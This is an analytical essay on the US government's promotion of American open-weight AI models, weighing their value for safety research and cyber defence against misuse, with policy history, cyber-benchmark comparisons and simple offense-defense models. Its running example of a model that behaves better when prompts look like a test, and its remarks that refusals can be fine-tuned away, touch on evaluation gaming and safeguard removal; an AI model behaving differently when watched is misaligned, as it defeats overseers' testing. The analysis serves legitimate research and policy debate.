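# Safety-research and defensive benefits of capable American open-weight models

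## Open-weight models and what the US government promoted

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download, run and change. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns inputs into outputs. US developers that have published open-weight models include Meta, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). Chinese developers that have done so include DeepSeek and Alibaba. Most of the best-known AI products use closed models, whose weights are not released. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, sell access to their strongest models but keep the weights private.

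In July 2025 the Trump administration came out in favour of open weights, and officials, companies and researchers have since argued about whether that was wise. Supporters expect open weights to improve AI safety research and the tools for defending computer systems. Critics answer that criminals and hostile states can use the models too, and that a developer cannot take back a model once people have downloaded it.

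### Weights and fine-tuning

To run a language model, software splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the lists by tables of weights, adds up the results and applies a few simple non-linear steps. The model then outputs a probability for every possible next token, written p(next token | text so far; θ), where θ stands for all the weights, often many billions of numbers. The intermediate numbers, called activations, change with each input, while the weights stay the same. Much of interpretability, the research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal workings, consists of reading and altering activations.

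Training is the search for a good θ. The developer starts with random weights, runs trillions of tokens of text through the model, and after each batch adjusts every weight slightly to make the actual next token more probable. For a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, this takes months on thousands of specialised chips.

Fine-tuning repeats the procedure, starting from the finished θ and using a much smaller set of examples. Each step updates θ to θ − η∇L(θ), where L measures the model's error on the new examples and η sets the size of the step. Since the model already has its general abilities, a few thousand examples can noticeably change its behaviour. Developers fine-tune models to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who has the weights can use the same procedure to remove those refusals or to train the model to spot malicious code.

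Developers measure a model's size by its number of weights, or parameters. A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 64 gigabytes of memory. That is too much for most laptops, but it fits on a single data-centre chip. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so they need less computation than models of the same size that use all of them.

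### From a chat window to full openness

Developers can offer different levels of access to a model. The narrowest is a chat service. The next is a programming interface (API), through which a customer's own software sends text to the model and receives the answer. Some developers also grant structured access, which lets vetted people privately use a closed model's internals or restricted functions on set terms. Any wider access involves giving others a copy of the model itself.

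| Level of access | What the user can see | What the user can change | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat service | The replies | The prompts | Hidden instructions, filters, accounts, the version in use |
| API | Replies, sometimes the probabilities of likely tokens | Instructions and output settings; sometimes fine-tuning on the developer's machines | Filters, monitoring, accounts, the version in use |
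| Structured access | The internals or functions that the terms cover | Whatever the terms allow | Who gets in, for how long and for what |
| Open weights | All weights and all activations | Anything in the finished model | The licence |
| Full openness | Training data and training code as well | The training itself, by running it again with changes | The licence |

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model behaves better when its prompt looks like a test. In a chat window, she can try a few dozen prompts and compare the replies. With an API, she can automate this and run ten thousand. With the weights, she can record the activations on test-like and ordinary prompts, look for a pattern that separates the two groups, suppress that pattern, and see whether the behaviour changes. That last experiment gives evidence about the cause, which replies alone cannot settle. If she also has the training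 data, she can look for the documents from which the model learned what a test looks like and train a smaller version without them.

According to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, users can host an open-weight model privately without sending data to the provider, and no provider can alter or retire their copy. AISI says some safety research requires access to weights, including part of its own Model Transparency team's work. However, a developer that releases a model's weights permanently loses most of its safeguards. It can no longer monitor use, ban accounts, fix flaws in its filters, or withdraw the model. Trained refusals remain in the model, but AISI notes that people with the weights can often reverse them easily.

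The access to weights that makes the researcher's experiment possible also removes the developer's control, and a developer cannot publish weights only to researchers. Structured access is meant to allow the research while the developer keeps control. How far it can replace open weights is one of the main disagreements in this subject.

Politicians and journalists often call any downloadable model "open-source", although most developers of such models publish neither the training data nor the full training code. The difference between open-weight and open-source models matters for the government's argument.

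### The Action Plan of July 2025

The White House published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Its section on speeding up innovation includes a passage headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". *The White House's plan for open models & AI research*, from the newsletter Interconnects, reproduces the passage in full, with comments by a writer who had helped draft Ai2's submission to the White House.

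Officials gave three practical reasons for supporting open models. Startups can build on them without depending on a closed provider. Businesses and government bodies can use AI without sending sensitive data to a vendor. And open models are "essential for academic research", because scientists often need a model's weights and training data for rigorous experiments. The White House also argued that open models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in parts of business and in research, and that America should therefore have leading ones "founded on American values".

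The academic reason is the one that bears on safety research. It mentions training data as well as weights, and most open-weight releases don't include training data, so only a fully open model meets it in full. The passage contains no argument about defending computer systems and doesn't mention misuse. People who now defend the policy by citing its benefits to safety and security are extending the research argument.

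On who decides, the officials were explicit: whether and how to release a model is "fundamentally up to the developer", and the government's part is to "create a supportive environment". They then recommended five actions:

- The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the White House science office and the National Science Foundation (NSF) should work with industry on a financial market for computing power, with spot and forward trading as in commodities, so that universities and startups need not sign long contracts with the big cloud companies.
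- The government should partner with technology companies to give researchers more access to private computing, models, data and software through the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a programme that lends such resources to academics.
- It should build a lean, lasting organisation to run NAIRR.
- The science office should publish a new national strategic plan for AI research and development.
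- The Commerce Department's telecommunications agency should bring interested parties together to spread the use of open models among small and medium-sized businesses.

None of the five measures requires companies to publish weights or pays them to do so. Four concern computing and research in general, and only the last mentions open models. *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in AGORA's archive of AI policy documents, classes the plan as applying mainly to the government and hardly to the private sector. Interconnects similarly said that the executive branch has few ways to spend money or make rules, but that it sends signals others follow. The newsletter also pointed to a weakness in the computing measures. If the government spreads a large pool of chips thinly across academia, no single group has enough to train a strong model, and NAIRR's small allocations are more useful for studying models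 than for building them.

Even as a signal, the passage was a change of direction. According to Interconnects, President Biden's executive order on AI required developers of models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to follow pre-release testing rules, whether the models were open or closed. A later Commerce Department report, however, was much more favorable to openness. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the new support unexpected because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared.

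### Money, computing and law since the plan

The clearest case of public money for open models came three weeks later, on 14 August 2025, when Ai2 (2025) announced $152 million for a project called Open Multimodal AI Infrastructure to Accelerate Science, led by the computer scientist Noah A. Smith. NSF contributed $75 million and the chip company Nvidia $77 million to produce a suite of fully open models for American scientists. In 2026 Ai2 reported that the project's Nvidia computing systems were coming into service and that other groups would be able to reuse and extend each training run.

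This kind of support best fits the plan's academic argument, because the recipients publish data and methods as well as weights. *NVIDIA, National Science Foundation Support Ai2 Development of Open AI Models* (Wells), Nvidia's announcement, describes the partnership as aligned with the Action Plan. The grant counts as promotion in the sense used here (government endorsement, funding, computing support or legislation meant to bring about more open-weight releases or wider use of them). But it is weak evidence about what the July endorsement achieved, because a research grant of that size takes far longer than three weeks to arrange.

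Congress has moved more slowly. Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act on 27 August 2026, and it was referred to the House Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152 (119th)*, 2026). A subcommittee approved it five days after its introduction. *Rep. Gabe Evans' Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), published by Evans' office, says the bill would require the Commerce Department to find out what keeps people from adopting American open models, work with companies and startups to remove those barriers, and publicly compare the models with those of "foreign adversaries" on adoption, cost, capability and performance. The department would also have to assess the foreign models for risks to data and supply chains, for censorship, for weak safeguards, and for help with chemical, biological,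 radiological or nuclear threats. Evans' office mentions encouraging guardrails in general but describes no matching assessment of American models.

The bill next needs the full committee's approval, and it will lapse if it has not passed both chambers when the present Congress ends in early January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that Democrats will then control both chambers. A related measure, the CREATE AI Act, has got further. It would make NAIRR permanent, carrying out one of the plan's recommendations, and the House Science Committee approved it in the summer as part of a package. But Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the package had reached the House floor by mid-September, though one of its sponsors hoped for a combined vote in December.

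The administration's most consequential step may be the reported exemption of open-weight models from its voluntary review of advanced models before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up the review out of concern about cyberattacks, and on 4 August White House staff explained its framework to company representatives. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people familiar with the policy as saying that the framework would not apply to open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), an account of the American reports by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that only closed American models with the most advanced cyber abilities would go to the government for testing, and that open models could still come under review later if their capabilities jumped. The White House had not published the text,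 so these accounts are the basis for what is known of the exemption's exact terms. Reuters has since described the exemption in the same way.

Open models seem to be exempt because they are less capable, which is true for now. But it is odd for the government to test models that a developer can still correct or withdraw after release while exempting open models, which nobody can correct or withdraw once they are out.

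By late November 2026 the administration had come close to committing itself to open-weight models. *Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times on 24 November, quotes a White House official who described "strong support" for such models as long-standing policy. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that the president and vice-president had pressed Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, partly because they saw him as the protector of American open-weight models. Huang, whose company sells chips used to run such models, had organised an industry letter against early restrictions on them. Two Republican committee chairs wanted to go further, with extra computing for American companies that develop open models and a ban on Chinese open models for federal agencies and contractors.

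Official support has had limits. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House left open-weight AI off its August list of 15 technologies critical to national security, and that its science office had not yet delivered an AI plan that was due. So far, the government's actions have mostly been endorsement, one large grant and a decision not to test.

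### What American developers have released

Google published Gemma 3 in March 2025, in sizes from 1 to 27 billion parameters. OpenAI followed on 5 August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger model has 117 billion parameters, of which about 5 billion are active for any one token, and the smaller has 21 billion. Ai2 released Olmo 3, a fully open family with versions of 7 and 32 billion parameters, in November 2025. A month later, Nvidia released the first model in its Nemotron 3 series, which has about 30 billion parameters, about 3 billion of them active at a time. Meta had been the largest American publisher of open weights with its Llama models, including one with 405 billion parameters released in July 2024. The Hindustan Times reported that Meta released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer on 10 August 2026.

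The release of gpt-oss 13 days after the Action Plan is weak evidence that the plan led to it, because OpenAI had announced in March 2025 that an open-weight model was on the way. The same caution applies to the rest of the list, because Google, Meta, Nvidia and Ai2 were all publishing weights before the government asked anyone to.

*An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a Manhattan Institute policy proposal from October 2026, describes American open releases as voluntary, one-off events that other developers cannot plan around, and gives this as a main reason so many of them build on Chinese models. The leading American laboratories do not publish the weights of even their older flagship models, partly because they fear distillation, in which a rival trains a smaller model to imitate a stronger one. Under the proposal, laboratories that want an antitrust exemption so they can cooperate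 on security would have to release capable open models on a predictable schedule, once independent evaluators had approved them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

If open models lag far behind the systems that cause the most worry, researchers may learn little about those systems by studying open models, and criminals gain little by downloading them. As the gap closes, both the research value and the danger of open models rise.

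In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best models of any kind in general abilities by about three months on average. In July 2026, AISI measured a longer lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks. That lag had been six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

The institute measured the gap by matching each open model with the earlier closed model that performed most like it and counting the months between their releases. One set of tests had 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, at four levels from technical novice to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. At every level, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus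 4.5, which was five months older.

The other tests were harder. In one, a model had to carry out a 32-step attack on its own in a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as a weaker closed model of similar age. AISI is less certain of this comparison than of the other, because it has few such networks and because a stalled attack may reflect poor long-range planning more than poor hacking.

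A lag in months can mislead because it measures how long ago a closed model reached the same level, not how far the frontier has moved since. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and neither GLM-5.2 nor DeepSeek V4-Pro came close enough to count as matching them. The Decoder reports that in a later joint test by the British and American institutes, Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 and set a record for open models on offensive cyber tasks, but still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin.

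All three of these open models are Chinese. AISI chose its two as the open models most likely to lead in cyber ability when they were released. The four-to-seven-month figure therefore doesn't directly measure the lag of American open models, which is presumably longer on these tasks. This complicates the case for promoting American models, since a researcher or an attacker who wants the strongest downloadable model can already get one from China.

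### The question

The benefit or harm of publishing a model is the difference it makes compared with what would have been available anyway. If a team would have run the same experiment on another open model, or through structured access to a closed one, the release saved the team some trouble but contributed little else to knowledge. Likewise, if a criminal would have done the same damage with another model, that damage doesn't count against the release.

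For government promotion the comparison needs one more step, because many American releases would have happened without it. Let B stand for the benefits of American open-weight models to safety research and defence, and H for the harm that people do with them. The question is whether

B(with promotion) − B(without promotion) > H(with promotion) − H(without promotion),

where "without promotion" means a world that still contains Chinese open models, closed models with whatever access their developers grant, and the American models that companies would have published of their own accord.

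## The arguments from principle

The two main arguments that open weights improve safety are that researchers need to look inside models to understand them and that people who defend computer systems need strong models of their own. Supporters mostly use these arguments against proposed restrictions. But a good reason not to ban releases is not necessarily a reason for the government to bring about more of them.

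### Why researchers want weights

Spelled out, the research argument has five premises:

1. Researchers can answer some questions about a model's safety only by examining or changing its internals.
2. People outside the laboratories ask questions that laboratory staff do not.
3. When anyone can download a model, anyone can check what others claim to have found in it.
4. No other form of access would do these jobs as well.
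5. Findings about open models also hold for the closed models that cause the most worry.

If all five are true, publishing weights produces safety knowledge that the world would otherwise lack. Supporters usually state only the first three.

The claim about internals is the best supported. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort outside testers' access into three grades. Black-box access covers prompts and replies, sometimes with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internals, and white-box access adds the rest, including gradients, which show how a small change in each weight would alter the output. Testers who rely on replies alone can miss a dangerous ability that the model did not display. Citing earlier experiments, Charnock and colleagues report that testers who can see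 activations probe a model's weaknesses more effectively.

*The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) says that academics have the expertise, perspective and independence to examine large models well, and that outside access also brings in social scientists and ethicists. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that if policy confines the ability to build the best models to a few companies, only those companies' researchers will have the deep access that safety research needs.

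To check another team's results, researchers need access to the same model. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (2023) notes that developers often make older closed models unavailable, although researchers still benefit from studying them. Researchers who download an open-weight model can keep using that version unchanged.

Downloading a model costs little compared with running it, though. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes models that are available from models that people can actually use. At early-2025 prices, the chips for running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000 with the weights compressed to one byte each, and $300,000 at the original two bytes, not counting servers and maintenance. Fully fine-tuning it takes 3.25 terabytes of memory. That is about 41 of the 80-gigabyte chips that the paper prices at $25,000 each, or roughly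 $1 million in total. Researchers can rent chips by the hour, and a model with 8 billion parameters runs on a personal computer. But only people with a good deal of money or a grant of computing time can check the largest open models for themselves. The Action Plan's computing measures may therefore do more for research on large models than its endorsement of openness.

### What structured access could supply

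The main reply to the research argument is that developers can provide much of what researchers need from the weights without giving them a copy. For example, the researcher who suspects that a model behaves better when its prompt looks like a test could run her whole experiment while the weights stayed on the developer's servers. She could get the activations through a special interface, specify which pattern to suppress, and read the altered model's replies.

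Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces of this kind, which offer some grey-box and white-box tools without direct access to the parameters. Developers can also use an API to give researchers a base model, the version before fine-tuning turns it into an assistant. Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs could extend this access. A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer where software can process data that the machine's operator cannot read. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer prove that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the inputs. Neither is ready for routine use at this scale, because the tools need to handle large computations more efficiently and enclaves still require all parties to be online at once.

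The idea is not new. According to *The Compute Divide*, OPT-175B, a language model that Meta built in 2022, had an access programme for researchers in universities, government and civil society.

Good structured access would meet most of researchers' need to examine model internals. It would also have one advantage over open weights, since researchers could study the frontier model itself instead of assuming that findings from a weaker model carry over. It would do less for independence, because the developer would choose who gets access, and a researcher with an unusual idea would have to justify it before having any results. It would do the least for replication. Every team that wanted to repeat an experiment would also need permission, and the developer would have to keep the old model running.

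### What developers offer now

Academics can currently get far less than that. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that were open to academic or non-profit researchers in September 2026, including several run by OpenAI and Anthropic. Six granted credits, two granted subscription seats, one allocated computing time, and one gave verified life-science organisations a mixed package. Credits and seats pay for more use of a service, which helps researchers run thousands of prompts but does not give them access to the model itself.

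Six of the ten programmes did not state how long access would last, and seven published no measure of whether anyone had used it or what resulted. Lavinda, a chemist at Yeshiva University, also traced an award she had received from an AI company, a workspace with 25 seats. University policy required a review before she could use it, and eighteen days after her request she had received only an automated ticket. This single case cannot show how common the problem is, but it shows that a developer can count access as granted before any research has begun.

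Organisations that test models for dangerous abilities get somewhat more access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) gives these examples of deeper access: pre-release tests by the American and British government institutes, and pilots with two non-profit testers, METR and Apollo Research. It adds that all outside access is at the developer's discretion. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that outside testers often had only black-box access, and had days when they needed weeks. Apollo and AISI, for example, had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) had already concluded that developers' interfaces lacked the depth and flexibility for much outside research.

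Developers have several reasons for holding back:

- **Intellectual property.** A tester who sees the probabilities of possible tokens can work out parts of a model's size and design from them. Testers who work for several companies may also carry know-how from one to another.
- **Security.** People who can fine-tune a model and study its filters learn how to get round them. A dishonest tester could use a version without refusals to plan a real attack.
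- **Cost.** Setting up accounts, secure rooms and supervision takes skilled staff, and long tests can delay a release.
- **Control over publication.** Charnock and colleagues list damage to a company's reputation, if worrying behaviour became public, among the risks of deeper access. They list non-disclosure agreements among the remedies.

The last item weakens the case that structured access can replace open weights. For the public, much of the point of outside testing is to learn about worrying behaviour. Testers who have signed a confidentiality agreement and need the same company's permission next time have reasons to be gentle that don't apply to someone who has downloaded the model.

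Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these problems with methods from other industries, such as temporary accounts, on-site reading rooms and a staff member assigned to the testers. If so, structured access is limited in large part because developers are unwilling to offer more. That limited access is part of why the research case for open weights is strong at present, and the case would weaken if developers, on their own or under government pressure, made structured access deeper and easier to get.

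### The defence argument

*Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the industry letter that Nvidia's Huang promoted, appeared on 24 July 2026. In Microsoft's copy, the signatories argue that because attackers will use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. Defenders must also be able to inspect and adapt these models and run them on their own machines, because relying on a few closed providers creates "single points of failure". The signatories conclude that policymakers should avoid premature restrictions on open models and should pay for computing, shared datasets and evaluation tools. They concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace.

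Narayanan and Kapoor give the best reasons to think that attackers will have strong AI regardless. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, training costs keep falling, and even today's costs are small for a state. Keeping the technology from spreading would take unprecedented international coordination. In a sequel, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they estimate that widely available AI is at most a few months behind the frontier, close to the four to seven months that AISI measured on cyber tasks.

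However, if attackers can download a strong model whatever America does, so can defenders, and one more American release adds little for either side. The argument supports promotion only if the two groups differ in some way. The most plausible difference is that criminals will use a model from anywhere, while an American hospital or government agency may distrust a Chinese model or be forbidden to run it. An American model of equal strength would then give these defenders a strong model they could use, while giving attackers almost nothing new.

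Past experience in software security gives some support to the claim that defenders gain from powerful tools. For years, security researchers have used fuzzers, which feed software malformed input until it fails, and symbolic execution, which works out mathematically what input would reach each part of a program. Both find flaws at a scale no human can match, and both are free to download. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these tools became mainly defensive because defenders know their own systems better than attackers do and can test them from the inside. Google has since added language models to its fuzzers.

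Yet the two also describe earlier transitions that went badly for a while, when fifteen-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. They expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk this time.

Hosted closed models can also find flaws in code, often better than open models can, so the case for defenders running a model themselves rests on what a hosted service may not allow. Defenders may need to work on data that must stay in-house, make requests that the provider's filters block, or keep using a model after the provider has withdrawn it. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that closed models refused to analyse the logs of an attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, which turned to open models on its own machines. Refusals are the easiest of these obstacles to remove without publishing weights, because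 a provider can relax its filters for defenders it has vetted.

### Single points of failure

The phrase covers several worries. The signatories worry that someone could breach or misuse a closed model, or that it could fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. Narayanan and Kapoor add the danger of monoculture. When many products rely on one model, an attacker who finds a flaw in it can exploit them all, as worms did with Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. They also object to any policy that relies on keeping models scarce, because it leaves no second line of defence if the weights leak or training becomes cheap.

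Running a model locally protects its user from a provider's outages, price rises and refusals. But open models can create a monoculture, just as closed ones can. If thousands of companies build on the same published weights, an attacker can study a private copy for as long as they like, and no vendor can push a fix to every user. More American models would reduce this danger only if they differed from one another and customers spread out among them.

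The signatories also compare open weights to open-source software, which they say proved more secure than secret code. But *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) describes the research on whether publishing source code helps attackers or defenders more as inconclusive. The comparison is also inexact. Programmers can read source code line by line and agree on a fix, but nobody can read billions of weights that way. And most people who run a program with a security hole want the fix, while a criminal who has removed a model's refusals does not want to install better ones.

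Narayanan and Kapoor are more cautious than the letter. They count open releases among the measures that help if AI develops like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend pursuing such measures "cautiously" for now and being ready to change course.

### Amodei's reply and the commercial interests

Three days after the letter appeared, Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban on open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He accepted the letter's claims about wider access to AI, competition and customer control. But he rejected the ideas that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely. He wants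 every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to undergo mandatory tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

Amodei's main example comes from biology, and he offers no comparable case for computer security, where the letter's argument is strongest. His remedy, testing before release, can measure how much a model would help an attacker, but it can't easily measure how fast thousands of hospitals and software companies would use the model for defence. Still, he is right that the signatories assert the balance without demonstrating it.

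Both sides stand to gain from their positions. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (2026) sorted the first 25 signatories into chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators, software and security companies, and venture funds. None sold access to a closed frontier model, and the model developers among them already published weights. Nvidia profits from any model that creates demand for chips, whoever built it. Anthropic and OpenAI depend on selling access to closed models, and Axios notes that both were preparing to sell shares to the public.

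OpenAI and Google signed the letter within days, so a company's business does not perfectly predict its position. Signing required little of them, since both already published some open models and the letter doesn't ask anyone to release more. The list has since grown to more than 250 names, including Hugging Face, where Solaiman works, and Interconnects. Anthropic has not signed. Amodei acknowledged that banning Chinese models would shield American AI companies from competition and said that this had never been his aim. Mandatory testing would also be less of a burden for a company that already tests its models than for a small developer of open ones. None of this refutes either argument, but it is a reason to look for a way to assess the balance without relying on either side's word.

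### How the balance shifts as both sides invest

Garfinkel and Dafoe, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked what happens to the success of attacks when attackers and defenders both put in more effort. One of their models concerns zero-days, flaws in software that attackers know about and defenders do not. A system has N flaws. Over some period, attackers make enough effort to find A of them and defenders enough to find D, with neither number larger than N. If the two sides search independently, each flaw that the attackers find has a chance D/N of being known to the defenders as well. The expected number of zero-days is therefore

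S = A × (1 − D/N).

Suppose both sides always make the same effort, x. Then S = x(1 − x/N), which rises until each side finds half of the flaws and falls after that. For a system with 10 flaws, the attackers have 1.6 zero-days when each side finds two flaws, 2.5 when each finds five, 1.6 again when each finds eight, and none when each finds all ten. Extra searching gives the attackers more zero-days at low effort, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, but few remain at high effort because the defenders have found nearly all the flaws.

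Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. They also found it in a model of ground invasions, but they don't claim it is universal. In their analysis of missiles fired at a warship, growth on both sides seems to favour the attacker throughout, because the defender cannot fill the air with interceptors.

An open model that finds software flaws has the same effect as extra effort by everyone who uses it. Whether this favours defenders depends on what share of the flaws they already find, how much each side's effort grows, how fast programmers introduce new flaws (the theoretical model assumes they introduce none), and how far the two sides' discoveries overlap. The security researcher Eric Rescorla argued that attackers rarely rediscover what defenders have found. If so, defensive searching does little to deprive attackers of zero-days, and more searching by both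 sides strongly favours attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe answer that automated tools may lead both sides to the same flaws, which would favour defence. An open model used by both sides could well have that effect, provided that defenders get to the flaws in time.

### An invented example

In the zero-day model, a flaw stops being useful to attackers as soon as defenders find it. In practice somebody has to write a patch, and every organisation that runs the software has to install it. A simple extension takes this into account:

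successful attacks = flaws attackers find × (1 − share defenders find × share of those patched in time).

In an example with invented numbers, attackers find 10 flaws and defenders find 30% of all flaws before an open model is released. Afterwards, attackers find 12 and defenders find 60%, so the release helps defenders far more in the search itself.

| Share of found flaws patched in time | Successful attacks before release | Successful attacks after release |
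|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7.3 | 5.5 |
| 47.6% | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| 40% | 8.8 | 9.1 |
| 0% | 10 | 12 |

If 90% of the flaws found are patched in time, for example, attacks after the release come to 12 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.9), or about 5.5. If fewer than roughly 48% are patched in time, the release increases attacks, even though it doubles the share of flaws that defenders find.

The calculation assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, so defenders find the same share of the flaws that attackers find as of all flaws. If both sides used the same model and defenders found 80% of the attackers' flaws after the release, attacks at the 40% patching rate would fall from 8.8 to about 8.2 instead of rising.

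The patching rate also differs between organisations. A large software company may patch nearly everything within days, while a small hospital may run old systems that it can't easily take offline. The same model release could therefore reduce attacks on the company and increase attacks on the hospital. The hospital may benefit more from help with installing patches than from a better model for finding flaws.

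Either rate needs time to improve. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner calls the lag between frontier models and widely available ones an "adaptation buffer", during which defenders can see what criminals will soon be able to do and prepare for it. She agrees with supporters of open models that trying to stop the spread of AI is the wrong approach, but complains that many of them stop there without addressing the danger. Promoting American open models could shorten the buffer, but only if it led to models stronger than the Chinese ones already available.

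### Why biology may be different

Amodei worries that sufficiently capable models might let people quickly turn pandemic-level viruses into weapons using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He points to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. Software companies can copy a patch to millions of machines at almost no cost, but a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time. In the invented example, the share patched in time would be close to zero, and giving defenders a better model would hardly matter. A buffer of a few months, which is useful in computer security, would be too short.

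Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks with pathogens for future work, so their result gives no assurance that more investment would eventually favour defence here.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a model supplies information, but an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that is hard to learn from text. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA, track dangerous materials and pay trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures work against any attacker, with or without AI, and take effect before an outbreak makes vaccines necessary.

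The disagreement depends largely on what an attacker would have to obtain. Screening can stop him, however good his model is, if the necessary materials and equipment pass through a few suppliers, but it will miss him if they are as widely available as Amodei fears. A government that promotes open weights based on Narayanan and Kapoor's argument would also need to have screening in place before a capable model is released, because it could not withdraw the model afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the federal government's record on this kind of preparation "underwhelming".

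## What counts of published research show

People on both sides of the debate agree that open weights help research, but few had checked what researchers do with them. In *The Use of Open Models in Research* (2025), Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reviewed several hundred papers to find out. Their results support the claim that weights let researchers do things a hosted model doesn't allow, but provide much less evidence about safety research in particular.

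### How the CSET team chose its papers

Miller and colleagues started with eight families of open models, each a set of related models from one developer. Four were American: OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, and Microsoft's Phi-3. Alibaba's Qwen and Qwen1.5 came from China, Mistral from France, and Falcon from the United Arab Emirates. To qualify, a family had to have been released by April 2024, include one of the 100 most-downloaded language models on Hugging Face, and appear at least four times on that site's performance leaderboard. The two Qwen families each failed one condition, but the team included them so that the sample would have some Chinese models.

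The team then searched a database of more than 260 million scholarly articles for papers that named one of the families in the title or abstract. They ranked the results by citations and took the top 100 for each family, leaving out papers with fewer than two citations. Three families had fewer than 100 such papers, so the total came to 557, or 516 without duplicates.

Next, they discarded papers that mentioned a model without using it, and papers that only prompted one, since a closed model would have worked for that. They checked the rest by hand and recorded a use only when they could quote a passage to prove it. This left 258 papers (242 without duplicates), published between 2019 and 2024, whose research required model weights in some way.

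For comparison, the researchers reviewed about 200 papers that named the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3 and found 129 that had used them. All 129 involved prompting, and none involved fine-tuning. Because OpenAI sold limited fine-tuning through its API, the researchers also searched for examples of its use and found eight papers, all using versions of GPT-3. These brought the comparison set to 137 papers, or 135 without duplicates.

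### Eight ways to use a model

Miller and colleagues sorted what researchers did into eight kinds of use.

| Use | What researchers do | Does it need weights? | Share of the 258 papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Train the model further for a particular task or subject | Mostly | 67% |
| Examination | Study its weights, activations or other internals | Mostly | 27% |
| Compression | Shrink it so that it runs on less hardware | Yes | 27% |
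| Modification | Change it in other ways, such as editing single layers | Yes | 16% |
| Continued pretraining | Train it further on large amounts of general text | Yes | 8% |
| Combination | Merge models, or join a language model to an image model | Yes | 8% |
| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how it runs on particular chips | Yes | 1% |
| Prompting | Send it inputs and study the outputs | No | Not counted |

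Many papers involved several uses, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

"Mostly" covers cases where a closed model's API offers a limited version of the same thing. In June 2025, OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted up to 512 megabytes of data and let customers choose among three training methods and adjust three numerical training settings. Customers could watch the model's error during training but could not see what had changed inside the model. Miller and colleagues compared the fine-tuning papers with this service and concluded that most of the papers' work would have been impossible on it. OpenAI also changed the service twice during their project, once halving the data limit from a gigabyte, which shows the risk of basing a research programme on access that a company can change.

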